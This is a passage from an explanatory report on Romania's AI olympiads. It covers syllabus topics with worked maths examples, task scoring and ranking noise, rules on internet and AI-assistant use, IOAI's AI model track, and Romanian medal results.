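The estimate must never be too high. If h for B were 10 instead of 2, B would have an f of 13 after step 2, and the program would accept the 7 km route and miss the shorter one. The syllabus introduces A* in the local round but heuristics for it only in the county round. Presumably local contestants would be given the estimates and county contestants would have to devise their own.

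### The county round: turning text into numbers

At county level, students learn to combine models. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting trains models one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

They also start on text. A model can only calculate with numbers, so the student has to convert each document first. The simplest way is a "bag of words", a count of how often each word occurs. Its weakness is that "the" usually wins. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying two quantities:

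TF = occurrences of the word in the document / words in the document

IDF = ln(number of documents / documents that contain the word)

Here are three documents of one sentence each:

1. The cat chased the mouse.
2. The cat slept.
3. The bank raised rates.

"The" is in all three, so its IDF is ln(3/3) = 0. "Cat" is in two, which gives ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405. Every other word is in one, which gives ln(3/1) ≈ 1.099. In the first sentence "cat" is one word of five, so its weight there is 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.08. The full result is:

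| Word | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 |
| chased | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| slept | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| bank, raised, rates (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Each column is now a list of numbers that a classifier can use. Multiplying two sentences' weights word by word and adding up the products gives a score for how similar they are. Sentences 1 and 2 score about 0.01, because of the word "cat", and sentences 1 and 3 score exactly 0. With raw counts the scores would have been 3 and 2, so the sentences about a cat and a bank would have looked almost as similar as the two about cats. Contestants who use scikit-learn, a popular Python library, will see different numbers because its default formula never reduces a word's weight to zero.

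### A method under the wrong heading

Clustering, another county topic, means sorting data into groups without labels. The syllabus lists four methods: k-means, DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN). K-NN is out of place here because it is normally a supervised method, and the syllabus for the 2026 international olympiad classes it as one (IOAI, 2025).

To classify a new message with k = 3, k-NN finds the three most similar messages in the training data. If two are spam and one is not, it marks the new message as spam. It needs labelled training data because it counts the neighbours' labels. K-means needs no labels. It picks k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing. Here k is the number of groups, while in k-NN it is the number of neighbours. The shared letter may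 be why the two methods were put together.

The mistake matters little to a student who learns both methods, but a student who trusted the heading might not think of using k-NN for a task with labelled data.

### The national round: neural networks

TF-IDF treats every pair of different words as equally unrelated, so "mouse" is no closer to "rat" than to "bank". Word vectors fix this by representing each word as a long list of numbers, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText, the three word-vector methods on the national list, learn these numbers from a large collection of text. FastText also uses fragments of words, which helps in a language such as Romanian, where one noun has many endings.

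The largest new topic is neural networks. A network consists of simple units, or neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a function. With the common sigmoid function, the output p is between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. For a yes-or-no label y, which is 1 or 0, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

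L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The derivative of L shows in which direction, and how strongly, each weight affects the loss. Differentiating L with respect to p gives (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and differentiating p with respect to z gives p(1 − p). Multiplying the two leaves just p − y. The gradient for each weight is therefore (p − y) times its input, and for the bias it is p − y. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

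new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose one neuron is being trained to detect spam. Input x₁ counts the word "prize" and x₂ counts "homework". The weights and bias start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first training message is spam (y = 1) and contains "prize" twice and "homework" once.

- **Output.** z = 0, so p = 0.5. The neuron is undecided, and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.
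- **Gradients.** p − y = −0.5. That gives −0.5 × 2 = −1 for the first weight, −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for the second and −0.5 for the bias.
- **Update.** w₁ = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, w₂ = 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and b = 0.25.

For the same message, z is now 1.5, p is about 0.82, and the loss has fallen to about 0.20. The neuron has also wrongly learned that "homework" suggests spam. A second step, on an ordinary message containing "homework" (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, y = 0), corrects this by lowering w₂ from 0.25 to about −0.06, and leaves w₁ unchanged.

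A single neuron of this kind is the same as logistic regression, so a national finalist has already met it in the local round. Stacking neurons in layers is new. Backpropagation applies the same chain of derivatives through the layers, from the output back to the first weights. Most of the remaining items help with training. Adam and RMSProp adjust the step size for each weight, and dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Convolutional networks, used mostly for images, detect the same small pattern anywhere in a picture, and recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time.

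The topic list for finalists in grades 9 and 10 includes backpropagation, which uses derivatives, but Romanian schools normally don't teach derivatives until grade 11. A grade 9 student can train a network by calling a library function without knowing any calculus, but has to learn it early to explain or fix the training.

### Reinforcement learning for the two oldest grades

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, not from correct answers. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The syllabus begins with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of such a problem: a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.

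Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every move the agent corrects the entry:

new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − Q)

Here r is the reward just received. The discount γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

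Imagine a robot in a maze whose table gives the action "go left" a value of 2 at a certain junction. It goes left and receives a reward of 1. The best action at the next junction has a value of 5. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5:

- The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.
- It exceeds the old value by 5.5 − 2 = 3.5.
- The corrected entry is 2 + 0.5 × 3.5 = **3.75**.

If the same thing happened again, the entry would rise to 4.625, and each repeat would halve the remaining distance to 5.5. The robot learns from a guess about the next junction, so it doesn't have to wait until it leaves the maze. Learning from such guesses is the idea behind temporal difference learning, which is also on the list and includes Q-learning.

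### How close is this to the IOAI syllabus?

The Romanian list of topics only partly matches the IOAI list. Both include Python, regression, decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles, clustering and basic neural networks. Beyond these, the Romanian list has more of what a traditional university course in AI covers, while the IOAI list has more on the large pretrained models that people now use.

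| Topic | Romanian draft | IOAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A*, minimax and other search | Local round | Not listed |
| Naive Bayes | Local round | Not listed |
| Recurrent networks | National round | Not listed |
| Reinforcement learning | National round, grades 11–12 | Not listed |
| Evaluation metrics, cross-validation | Not listed | Listed |
| Attention and transformers | Not listed | Listed |
| Object detection, image segmentation | Not listed | Listed |
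| Image generation | Not listed | Listed |
| Speech and other audio | Not listed | Listed |
| Pretrained models | Using them | Using and fine-tuning them |

IOAI excludes any topic it does not list, so a student preparing for the contest in Astana would have had no direct use for A* or Q-learning. Search is still good programming practice, and a broader course may help more in IAIO's theory round.

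The omission of metrics and cross-validation is harder to defend. A contestant who cannot tell accuracy from F1 may improve the wrong score. Cross-validation, which tests a model on several parts of the training data in turn, is among the best protections against memorising. The drafters may have thought both too obvious to list, since anyone who practises on old tasks will meet them.

IOAI also states whether students must know each item in theory, in practice or both, which the Romanian draft does not. IOAI's *Syllabus* page defines theory as understanding why a method works, and practice as knowing when to use it and how to run it in code. Its example for practice is the Adam optimizer, which contestants should know when to use, though they need not know its inner workings. Of the 17 topics in vision, text and audio, 14 are practice only. The exceptions are convolutional layers, language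 modelling and pretrained text encoders (networks that turn text into vectors). The basics of neural networks, including the gradient step above, require both theory and practice.

This makes the IOAI list less daunting than it looks. If a task calls for a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, contestants have to get one working within a few hours, but they don't have to derive the mathematics behind it.

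### What the 2025 camp added

The selection camp of June 2025 covered many of the missing topics. According to IOAI, professors taught vision transformers, fine-tuning of language models, multimodal learning and logical reasoning.

A transformer is a network built around attention. For each word in a text, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A vision transformer does the same with pieces of an image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 "words".

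Fine-tuning means taking a model that someone else has trained on a huge amount of data and training it a little further on one's own examples. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory. One method that uses less, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights has a million numbers. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two smaller tables, one 1,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 1,000, which have 16,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many. This reduction can determine whether students are able to finish fine-tuning within a contest day.

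Multimodal learning uses several kinds of data together, for example to match photographs with captions. IOAI's 2026 list includes it, along with transformers and fine-tuning, but not logical reasoning.

The camp therefore taught the modern part of the international syllabus as well as reviewing the national one. A finalist who had learned only the material for the earlier rounds would have first seen the modern part there, about six weeks before Beijing. The 2025–26 draft doesn't name the "extra topics" for the team exams, but they are probably similar.

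### What do ordinary schools teach?

The April 2026 contestants all studied under the old school curricula. The order approving new ones came out in January 2026 (Tribuna Învățământului, *Ordinul de ministru care aprobă programele școlare pentru învățământul liceal*), but they apply only from the grade 9 class that started that September. *Cum va arăta noul an școlar în România* (Mărăcine, 2026) describes that class as the first in almost 20 years to follow new curricula.

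Under the old system, informatics lessons were mainly about algorithms, and many students probably learned them in C++, though the evidence for the language is indirect. SEPI's *Analiza impactului programei de informatică bazată exclusiv pe limbajul Python* (2025), a critique by a Romanian informatics association, calls the exclusive use of Python the defining novelty of the proposed curricula compared with the old ones. A student who was good at school informatics would have come to the olympiad well prepared for graph search but largely unprepared for anything that involves data.

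Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Programa școlară pentru disciplina Informatică* (2025), a draft from November 2025, sets out the new plan for classes that specialise in mathematics and informatics. The final version may differ. The draft makes Python the main language and gives informatics two hours a week in grades 9 and 10, four in grade 11 and three in grade 12. It also introduces machine learning, with practical work such as classifying images and predicting values. The grade 9 goals cover lists, sorting, files and number algorithms, so machine learning most likely comes later.

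SEPI objects to the order of teaching because, it argues, Python hides things beginners need to see. For example, Python reads whatever the user types as text, so a student must convert "5" into a number before understanding what a data type is. SEPI also considers two hours a week too little for the material. It would teach C++ in grades 9 and 10, both languages in grade 11, and Python in grade 12, with AI libraries only in that last year.

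The ministry answers that Python's simple syntax lets students concentrate on the problem, and that data analysts and AI developers use it widely. SEPI may well be right about how to train software engineers, but its plan would be almost no use for the AI olympiad, because contestants need Python for the first round in grade 9 and most would not see an AI library at school until their last chance to compete.

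Not all students take informatics as a specialist subject. Under the new framework, only mathematics and informatics classes, including military ones, study it for all four years, while natural science classes study it for two. Some schools add their own courses. *Informatica aplicata si inteligenta artificiala* (Maria, 2026) sets out a grade 9 course at the Tudor Vladimirescu National College in Târgu Jiu, for one hour a week in 2026–27.

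In October 2026 high schools also gained an optional course called "Artificial intelligence and digital citizenship". Curierul Național's *Liceele din toată țara pot introduce un opțional de literație* (2026) describes it as the first national optional curriculum in AI literacy, open to students in any specialisation, with no programming required. Each school decides whether to offer it, according to Newsring's *Liceele decid dacă introduc disciplina IA și cetățenia digitală în oferta anuală* (2026). Timpul.md's *Inteligența artificială, disciplină opțională pentru elevii de liceu din România* (2026) lists personal data, deepfakes, discrimination and copyright among the topics. The course does not prepare students for the olympiad, in which they train models.

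### Where students learn the rest

Most of the preparation happens outside class, and much of it is free. The syllabus recommends Nitro AI Judge, where students can solve practice problems all year and get used to the format, and Nitro's video channel, which has lessons for every round and the recordings from past squads. Students who don't reach the camp can still watch some of what was taught there. IOAI also links to free courses from its syllabus page.

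Free material does not replace a teacher who can tell students what to learn first. Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist in 2025, made this point in a comment that IOAI reprinted from Radio Iași's website. She said reliable resources were hard to find because AI was so new as an academic subject, and she valued the olympiad as a way for students to find out where they stood. Older contestants fill some of the gap. In October 2026, a group of Romanian olympiad students organised RAISE, a one-day AI conference at Politehnica for pupils from middle school upwards, with introductory talks and a competition (Tătaru, 2026, in *Înscrieri*).

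## What are the tasks like, how are they scored, and may students use AI?

In a typical task, students receive labelled data, build a model and upload its predictions to an online judge, which scores them from 0 to 100. Romania's draft syllabus allows unrestricted internet access in the first round. In 2025, IOAI allowed only seven websites and one fairly weak AI assistant.

### What the tasks ask for

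In the county round of April 2025, Romanian students trained a model on a table of data that included the answers, then predicted the missing answers in another table. The national final in May covered images and text. One task was to classify Byzantine musical notation, the signs that Orthodox church singers read, and another was to tell human writing from AI-generated text.

IOAI's tasks are more varied and sometimes odder. Before the 2024 contest in Burgas, teams had to make an image generator draw a zebra when asked for a giraffe, and a giraffe when asked for a zebra. They could change the network's weights but not the wording of the request. The variation set in Burgas was to make the generator add a hydrant to its pictures of cows.

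The tasks in Astana in August 2026 included putting audio sequences in order, predicting a robot's next action and finding the point at which AI-generated text began, according to The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad*. The last task resembles the Romanian text task but is harder, because the model has to find a position in the text rather than choose between two labels.

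### One task from start to finish

The example below uses the human-or-AI task from the 2025 final. The subject is real, but the data, steps and numbers are invented for illustration.

Contestants must decide whether a person or a language model wrote each short Romanian text, and they are scored on accuracy. They get 2,000 labelled texts, half of each kind, and another 800 without labels. According to the task statement, the unlabelled texts come from different websites. The judge uses 400 of the missing labels for provisional scores during the contest and the other 400 for the final result.

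The organisers also supply a baseline, a very simple program that produces a valid submission. Here it labels every text of more than 150 words as AI, and it is right 60% of the time, a little better than guessing at random.

A sensible contestant first uploads the baseline's output to check the file format, then sets aside 400 of the labelled texts and trains only on the other 1,600. Testing on the 400 lets them compare ideas without using the judge.

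The first real attempt, using TF-IDF word weights and logistic regression, takes a few minutes and reaches 74% on the private test. The contestant then reads the texts and notices that many of the human writers typed without Romanian diacritics (writing "s" for "ș"), while the AI texts nearly always have them. The model has learned to detect diacritics. That shortcut may fail on texts from other websites, so the contestant strips the diacritics from every text and trains again. Accuracy falls to 72%, but the model now relies on wording and will probably do better on the hidden texts.

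The contestant then fine-tunes a pretrained text encoder on the same 1,600 texts and reaches 80%. The two models make different mistakes, so the contestant averages their probabilities and reaches 83%. For example, if logistic regression gives a text a 40% chance of being AI-written and the encoder gives it 70%, the average is 55%, and the text gets the label "AI".

Finally, the contestant retrains both models on all 2,000 texts and uploads a file with two columns, the number of each text and its predicted label. The judge shows a provisional accuracy of 82%. The final accuracy, calculated after the contest from the other 400 labels, is 81%, or 324 correct answers.

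Contestants submit a file of predictions for some tasks, but in 2025 IOAI could also ask for their code or trained models. It allowed no extra time for training, so contestants had to finish training their networks within the six hours.

### How a result becomes points

The organisers have to convert each result to a score on a common scale, because an accuracy of 81% might be poor on an easy task but far above anyone's result on a hard one.

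The 2025 Romanian rounds ran on the platform Nitro AI Judge. IOAI reports that the organisers calibrated every task so that contestants could reach 100 points, whatever the metric. The platform had a live leaderboard. Students could send in questions privately, and any answer automatically became public, so nobody gained an advantage by asking. The ROAI organisers planned to use Nitro again in 2026, but it is unclear whether ONIA used it.

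IOAI's description of Nitro does not include a formula. The simplest one that fits sets the baseline at 0 points and a target chosen in advance at 100:

points = 100 × (result − baseline) / (target − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.60 and a target of 0.90, the contestant in the example gets

100 × (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 70 points

The same formula lets tasks with different metrics count equally. If another task has a baseline F1-score of 0.30 and a target of 0.45, an improvement of 0.15 on that task is worth as much as an improvement of 0.30 on this one.

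IOAI's 2025 formula has the same shape, but the best contestant can raise the top of the scale. In the worked example in IOAI's rules, the baseline has an accuracy of 60%, the committee's solution 95% and the best contestant 90%. The top of the scale is the higher of 90% and 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, so it is 90%. A contestant with 85% then gets

100 × (85 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 83.33 points

If nobody had done better than 85%, the top would have been 85.5%, and the same submission would have earned 98.04 points, almost 15 more than it earned with one rival ahead.

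The next table compares the two methods on the example task, assuming the best contestant reaches 0.94 and the fixed scale stops at 100.

| Accuracy | Fixed target of 0.90 | IOAI method, best contestant at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 33.3 | 29.4 |
| 0.81 | 70.0 | 61.8 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 88.2 |
| 0.94 | 100 | 100 |

With a fixed target, students know what they are aiming for, and a score means the same thing whoever else enters. That consistency matters in a selection with a minimum score, such as the 60 points that Romania's general olympiad rules require for the national final. The weakness of a fixed target is that the contestants with 0.90 and 0.94 tie at the top. IOAI's method separates them, which is useful in a final whose main purpose is to rank very strong students. It also protects the organisers when they misjudge a task, because a single contestant can raise the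 top of the scale above a weak committee solution.

### How much of a ranking is chance?

The 400 hidden texts are only a sample of all the texts the model might have to classify. Another 400 would have given a slightly different accuracy. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for an accuracy p on n independent examples is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.81 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400) ≈ 0.02. The baseline and target are only 0.30 apart, so 0.02 of accuracy corresponds to about 6.5 points. A 95% range for the model's score, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 57 to 83 points.

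This can decide who advances. Suppose the contest consists of this one task, and a model would average 65 points over many different test sets. It would still score below a 60-point minimum about 23% of the time. If the contest instead averaged the scores from three similar tasks, the risk would drop to about 10%. Larger test sets also help, but halving the error takes four times as many examples.

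Two contestants face the same hidden texts, which makes comparing them somewhat fairer than the range of 57 to 83 suggests. An unusually hard batch of texts lowers both scores, and the gap between them depends only on the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one contestant gets 332 right and another 324, a difference of 6.7 points, and that exactly one of them is right on 40 texts. The leader is right on 24 of those and the other on 16. A fair coin tossed 40 times comes up heads at least 24 times in about 13% of cases, so the lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

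Real results include both kinds of gap. Kattis' *AI-olympiadens Final 2025* (2025) gives the standings of a Scandinavian AI olympiad with five tasks worth 100 points each. The winner had 422.55 points and the runner-up 310.64, a difference far too large to put down to luck. Fifth and sixth place were only 2.54 points apart. On a task like the one above, one correct answer is worth 0.83 points, so about three texts would have covered that gap.

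The medal cut-offs at IOAI have the same problem, since students just above and just below a cut-off may be equally good. In 2025, gold went to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, silver to the rest of the top quarter and bronze to the rest of the top half. The standard error covers only the choice of test examples, but training a neural network also involves random choices, so the same code can give slightly different results each time it runs.

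### Overfitting to the leaderboard

A live leaderboard tells students whether their ideas work, but it also gives them a way to improve their score without improving their model.

The most direct trick is to change one answer at a time. If a contestant switches the label of one text from "human" to "AI" and the accuracy rises by 1/400, or 0.0025, the new label is right, and if it falls by the same amount, the old one was. Four hundred uploads would reveal all the provisional labels, and the contestant would reach 100% accuracy on them without a model.

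Most overfitting is less deliberate. A contestant might upload 50 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 0.81. Some will do better than others on the provisional texts by luck. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 2.25 standard errors too high, with an accuracy of 0.854. The leaderboard would show 85 points for a model worth 70. Versions of one model usually share many of their errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it always inflates the score of the contestant who tries most often and keeps the best result.

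The usual remedy is to compute final scores on data that was never used for the leaderboard, as in the example above. Contestants then gain nothing from extracting labels or picking versions that scored well by luck. IOAI used separate validation and test data for this purpose. In 2025, its contestants could see the baseline and the best score so far but not the other contestants' rankings, while spectators outside the hall could follow the full leaderboard. It is unclear whether Nitro kept a second dataset for the Romanian rounds.

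Organisers can also cap the number of uploads. In the Scandinavian final, the fourth-placed contestant made 48 attempts at one task and scored 48.34 points, while the winner scored 78.81 with five attempts. Repeated attempts don't make up for the lack of a good idea, but they can change the ranking of contestants of similar ability.

### May students use the internet and AI?

The only specific rule for Romania is in the draft *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială*, which allows unrestricted internet access in the local round. The draft does not mention AI assistants or set internet rules for the county round, the national final or the selection exams. The olympiads' full regulations may cover all of this.

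In practice, unrestricted internet access includes chatbots. If ROAI adopted the rule, students could have asked an AI system to write their whole solution over 16 days in early 2026. They were probably working at home, where a ban on chatbots would have been almost impossible to enforce. At least two other countries have openly allowed ChatGPT in the early online rounds of their selections, and one of them then held a supervised exam.

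That is a reasonable plan if the first round is meant to attract students and the selection happens in the supervised rounds. It works less well if the local round eliminates many students. Someone who did the work alone could then lose a place to someone who had a chatbot do it, and students who pay for the strongest models would have an advantage over those who use free ones.

IOAI has more detailed rules. In May 2025 it planned to give contestants ChatGPT 4o to improve their code, find bugs and answer questions. IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) explains that the committee left out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and anything more advanced because they were "too powerful for the educational objectives". By August the organisers had limited contestants to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, with at most 4,000 tokens (around 3,000 English words) per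 query. They banned other chatbots and coding assistants.

The committee also removed from the list of permitted websites GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. It worried that students might bring finished code from the at-home problems into the contest, since the first day builds on those problems. It refused to allow arXiv, a repository of research papers, because the code in some papers could give an unfair advantage and students would have little time to read the papers properly. Tools that automatically choose and tune a model were also unavailable, since the contest largely tests these skills.

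| | Internet | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian local round (2025–26 draft) | Unrestricted | Not mentioned |
| Later Romanian rounds (same draft) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| IOAI 2025 | Six technical websites and a translation site | GPT-4o-mini only |
| IOAI 2026 | Separate list, contents unconfirmed | Separate rules, contents unconfirmed |

The permitted sites in 2025 included Hugging Face, which hosts pretrained models, but contestants could not download them. They could use only the models that came with the installed software, so the site was mainly useful for its documentation. All contestants had identical computers and graphics processors with at least 24 GB of memory, and the organisers recorded their screens.

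For Astana, IOAI put the rules on language models, permitted websites and evaluation limits in a technical appendix. At a meeting in June 2026, the organisers also discussed a proctoring app, which monitors contestants' computers. The organisers may have kept the 2025 approach, but they would at least have had to reconsider how powerful an assistant to allow, because one that counted as too powerful in 2025 was well behind the leading models a year later.

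Some programming olympiads avoid that problem by banning AI completely. The Australian Maths Trust's *2026 AIO Coordinator Instruction Sheet*, for the Australian Informatics Olympiad, tells supervisors to make sure that students use no AI tools, including assistants inside their text editors.

A ban on AI assistants is easier to justify in a programming contest, where the student's own algorithm is the whole answer. In an AI contest, a student can get good code from an assistant and still have to work out why a model relies on diacritics. Giving everyone the same weak assistant probably narrows the gap between fast and slow programmers, but with a strong one, scores would depend as much on the assistant as on the student.

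### How well do AI systems do on olympiad tasks?

Published results from 2026 are mainly about programming olympiads. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared the scores of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on three past tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with the average contestant's scores.

| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average contestant, all three tasks | 36.84 to 38.45 |
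| GPT-5.5, worst task (Migrations) | 24.88 |
| GPT-5.5, best task (Prisoner Challenge) | 67.04 |

The model did better than the average contestant on only one of the three. But it ran at a medium reasoning setting and had one attempt at each solution, while the students had five hours for three tasks and could submit up to 50 times per task. It also wasn't the strongest model available when the results came out in October. The scores are therefore a rough minimum for what AI could do.

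All three tasks and their solutions were published before the model's training cutoff of 1 December 2025, so it may have seen the answers, which would skew the results in the opposite direction. It may have seen answers to older tasks more often, because those tasks have had longer to collect discussion online. With only three tasks, the researchers could not separate this effect from ordinary differences between the problems.

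Test conditions affect scores so much that even one tester's results may not be comparable over time. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs them on IOI tasks with the official test data. Its earlier setup let the AI agent call a grading tool while it worked. The company later removed the tool and now reports the two sets of results on separate leaderboards.

Feedback of that kind probably matters even more in an AI olympiad. Nearly every task has a score that the contestant can try to raise, and an agent that can run code and see its score could keep testing ideas for six hours without getting tired. A single-attempt result on programming tasks is weak evidence of how well such an agent would do.

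### How IOAI tested AI models on its own tasks

IOAI responded with the separate track for AI models in Astana. Under the rules IOAI (2026) published in June, each system got three problems in each of two six-hour sessions and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. Organisers released the tasks to the AI track's entrants when the students began.

In IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a human operator may start an AI system with a short prompt that IOAI supplies, and may enter a standard "continuation" prompt if the system stops. The operator may also restart a failed connection but may not correct or improve an answer. To win an award, an organisation must submit a full record of what its system did, so that a jury can check for human help.

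Within half an hour of each session, the system also has to write a short report on how it solved each problem. The entrants declare which tools they used, how much the run cost and how much text the model processed. These declarations would distinguish a system that wins by spending thousands of dollars on computing from one that does nearly as well for ten dollars.

It is unclear how the AI entrants did. IOAI planned to publish verified rankings about six weeks after opening the track to the wider public on 10 August. Those rankings may not show whether AI beats the students, because IOAI scores each system relative to the best AI result on the task and publishes only its percentile among the AI entrants. The top system would get the same percentile whether the field was weak or strong. Any comparison with students has to come from IOAI, "in bounded form". An organisation that dislikes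 its result can appear under a pseudonym, but it then can't win an award.

The track partly follows an idea that Cruz and Aji (2026) proposed in *LLM Olympiad* for testing language models. They argue that published scores can be misleading because developers tune their models to well-known tests, or because the models have already seen the questions in training. They propose a sealed exam in which the organisers keep the problems secret, every developer submits a finished system in advance, and all systems run in the same environment. Afterwards, the organisers release the tasks and code so that others can check the results.

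IOAI's track has the secret tasks and the later release, but none of the other features. Organisations run their systems on their own hardware with any tools they like, and only the final scoring uses identical machines. This makes it easier for companies with unreleased models to take part, but a high rank may reflect a larger computing budget as well as a better model.

IOAI promised to publish the 2026 tasks and datasets within six weeks of the contest, so anyone can now run a model on them and compare its raw scores with the students'. This comparison will become less reliable as the solutions spread and later models train on them. National organisers have the same problem when they reuse old tasks in a round that allows internet access, because a chatbot may already have the answer.

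## How did the Romanian teams do abroad?

Romanian students won medals at all four international AI olympiads they entered between August 2025 and August 2026. Excluding the official CEOAI team, whose full line-up is unconfirmed, they filled 28 places and won 27 medals. However, about half of all contestants at these olympiads get a medal.

| Contest | Selected through | Romanians | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Contestants |
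|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI, Beijing, August 2025 | 2025 olympiad | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 284 |
| IAIO, Ljubljana, February 2026 | 2025 olympiad | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | About 95 |
| CEOAI, Cluj-Napoca, July 2026: guest delegation | ROAI 2026 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 94, probably without guests |
| CEOAI, Cluj-Napoca, July 2026: official team | ONIA 2026 | At least 3 | 3 medals, colours unconfirmed | | | As above |
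| IOAI, Astana, August 2026 | ONIA 2026 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 440 |

### Who gets a medal?

IOAI sets its medal cutoffs from the final ranking, so nobody knows in advance what score will earn a medal. Under its 2025 rules, the cutoffs are the highest scores at which at least a twelfth of contestants get gold, at least a quarter get gold or silver, and at least half get a medal.

Students in GAITE, the easier contest for newcomers, have a separate ranking and receive awards instead of medals. A contestant who misses a medal gets an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the field scored higher.

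The organisers in Beijing gave the 284 contestants 24 gold, 47 silver and 71 bronze medals, exactly the minimum in each case. A twelfth of the contestants (23.7, rounded up to 24) won gold, a quarter (71) won gold or silver, and half (142) won a medal of some kind.

### Beijing, August 2025

Tudor-Ștefan Mușat, from Tudor Vianu in Bucharest, won Romania's only gold in Beijing. All seven of his teammates won silver or bronze, according to the University of Bucharest's *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Russia was the only other country with eight medals.

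Romania's rank among the countries depends on how one counts medals. A user of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, ranked countries by golds, then silvers, then bronzes, and Romania came seventh. The points below follow a common alternative, which gives three for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze.

| Country | Gold–silver–bronze | Place by golds | Points | Total medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
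| Russia | 6–1–1 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| Poland | 3–3–1 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| India | 3–2–1 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Kazakhstan | 3–1–3 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Vietnam | 3–1–3 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Singapore | 2–5–0 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Romania | 1–4–3 | 7 | 14 | 8 |

Romania would have tied with India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam for fourth place on points, and with Russia for first place on total medals.

The University of Bucharest says 53 countries took part in Beijing, while Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology centre, says there were 77 teams from 61 countries. The Codeforces table has 53 rows, but two are for Japan and one is for a team under IOAI's own name, so it lists 51 countries and territories. Astana Hub's figure may include countries that competed only in GAITE.

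### Ljubljana, February 2026

At the IAIO in Ljubljana, David Tache won silver, and Alexandru-Dumitru Ardelean and Rareș-Ștefan Stanciu won bronze. Alexandru Lensu came 57th, nine places below the last medallist. None of the four had competed in Beijing, so Romania sent 12 different students abroad from the 2025 olympiad, and 11 of them won medals.

This result is weaker than the one in Beijing, possibly because the organisers sent their best eight students to IOAI and the next four to IAIO. But they may have divided the places differently, and the theory round in Ljubljana tested other skills.

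IRCAI awarded 9 gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze medals. The margins between medals were sometimes small. According to UOI's *IAIO 2026* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian team, the student in 24th place won silver with 149.99 points and the one in 26th won bronze with 147.57.

About 95 students probably competed. Before the event, IRCAI (2026) expected 102 students from 26 countries, and afterwards it reported 98 from 24. The Romanian account gives 95 students from 25 countries, and the Ukrainian account gives 95 from 24. The medal count of 48 fits 95 slightly better than 98, because it is half of 95, rounded up. Perhaps a few students registered but did not sit the tests.

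The much higher figure in Tribuna Învățământului is almost certainly wrong. Even if the newspaper counted some of the 50 mentors and team members who came to Ljubljana, that would not explain why it reported 38 countries.

### Cluj-Napoca, July 2026

At CEOAI, Emil-Andrei Burloi won gold with the third-best result in the contest, and the other seven ROAI students won silver, according to Agerpres' *Olimpiada Europeană de Inteligență Artificială* (2026). The team's guest status evidently affected Burloi's official place but not his medal, since the press release still lists it as gold. With the official team's three medals, Romania won at least 11 in Cluj-Napoca.

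CEOAI's medal rules are unconfirmed, but the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI), on which it is modelled, awards medals to about half of all contestants, including guests. CEOI 2024 set the ratio of gold to silver to bronze at roughly 1:2:3, so about a twelfth of contestants would win gold and about a quarter would win gold or silver, the same shares as at IOAI. If CEOAI followed this pattern, all eight ROAI students finished in about the top quarter.

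The Romanians had some home advantage at CEOAI because it ran on Nitro AI Judge, the platform they knew from their own selection. However, IOAI had announced that other accredited countries could also use it for training.

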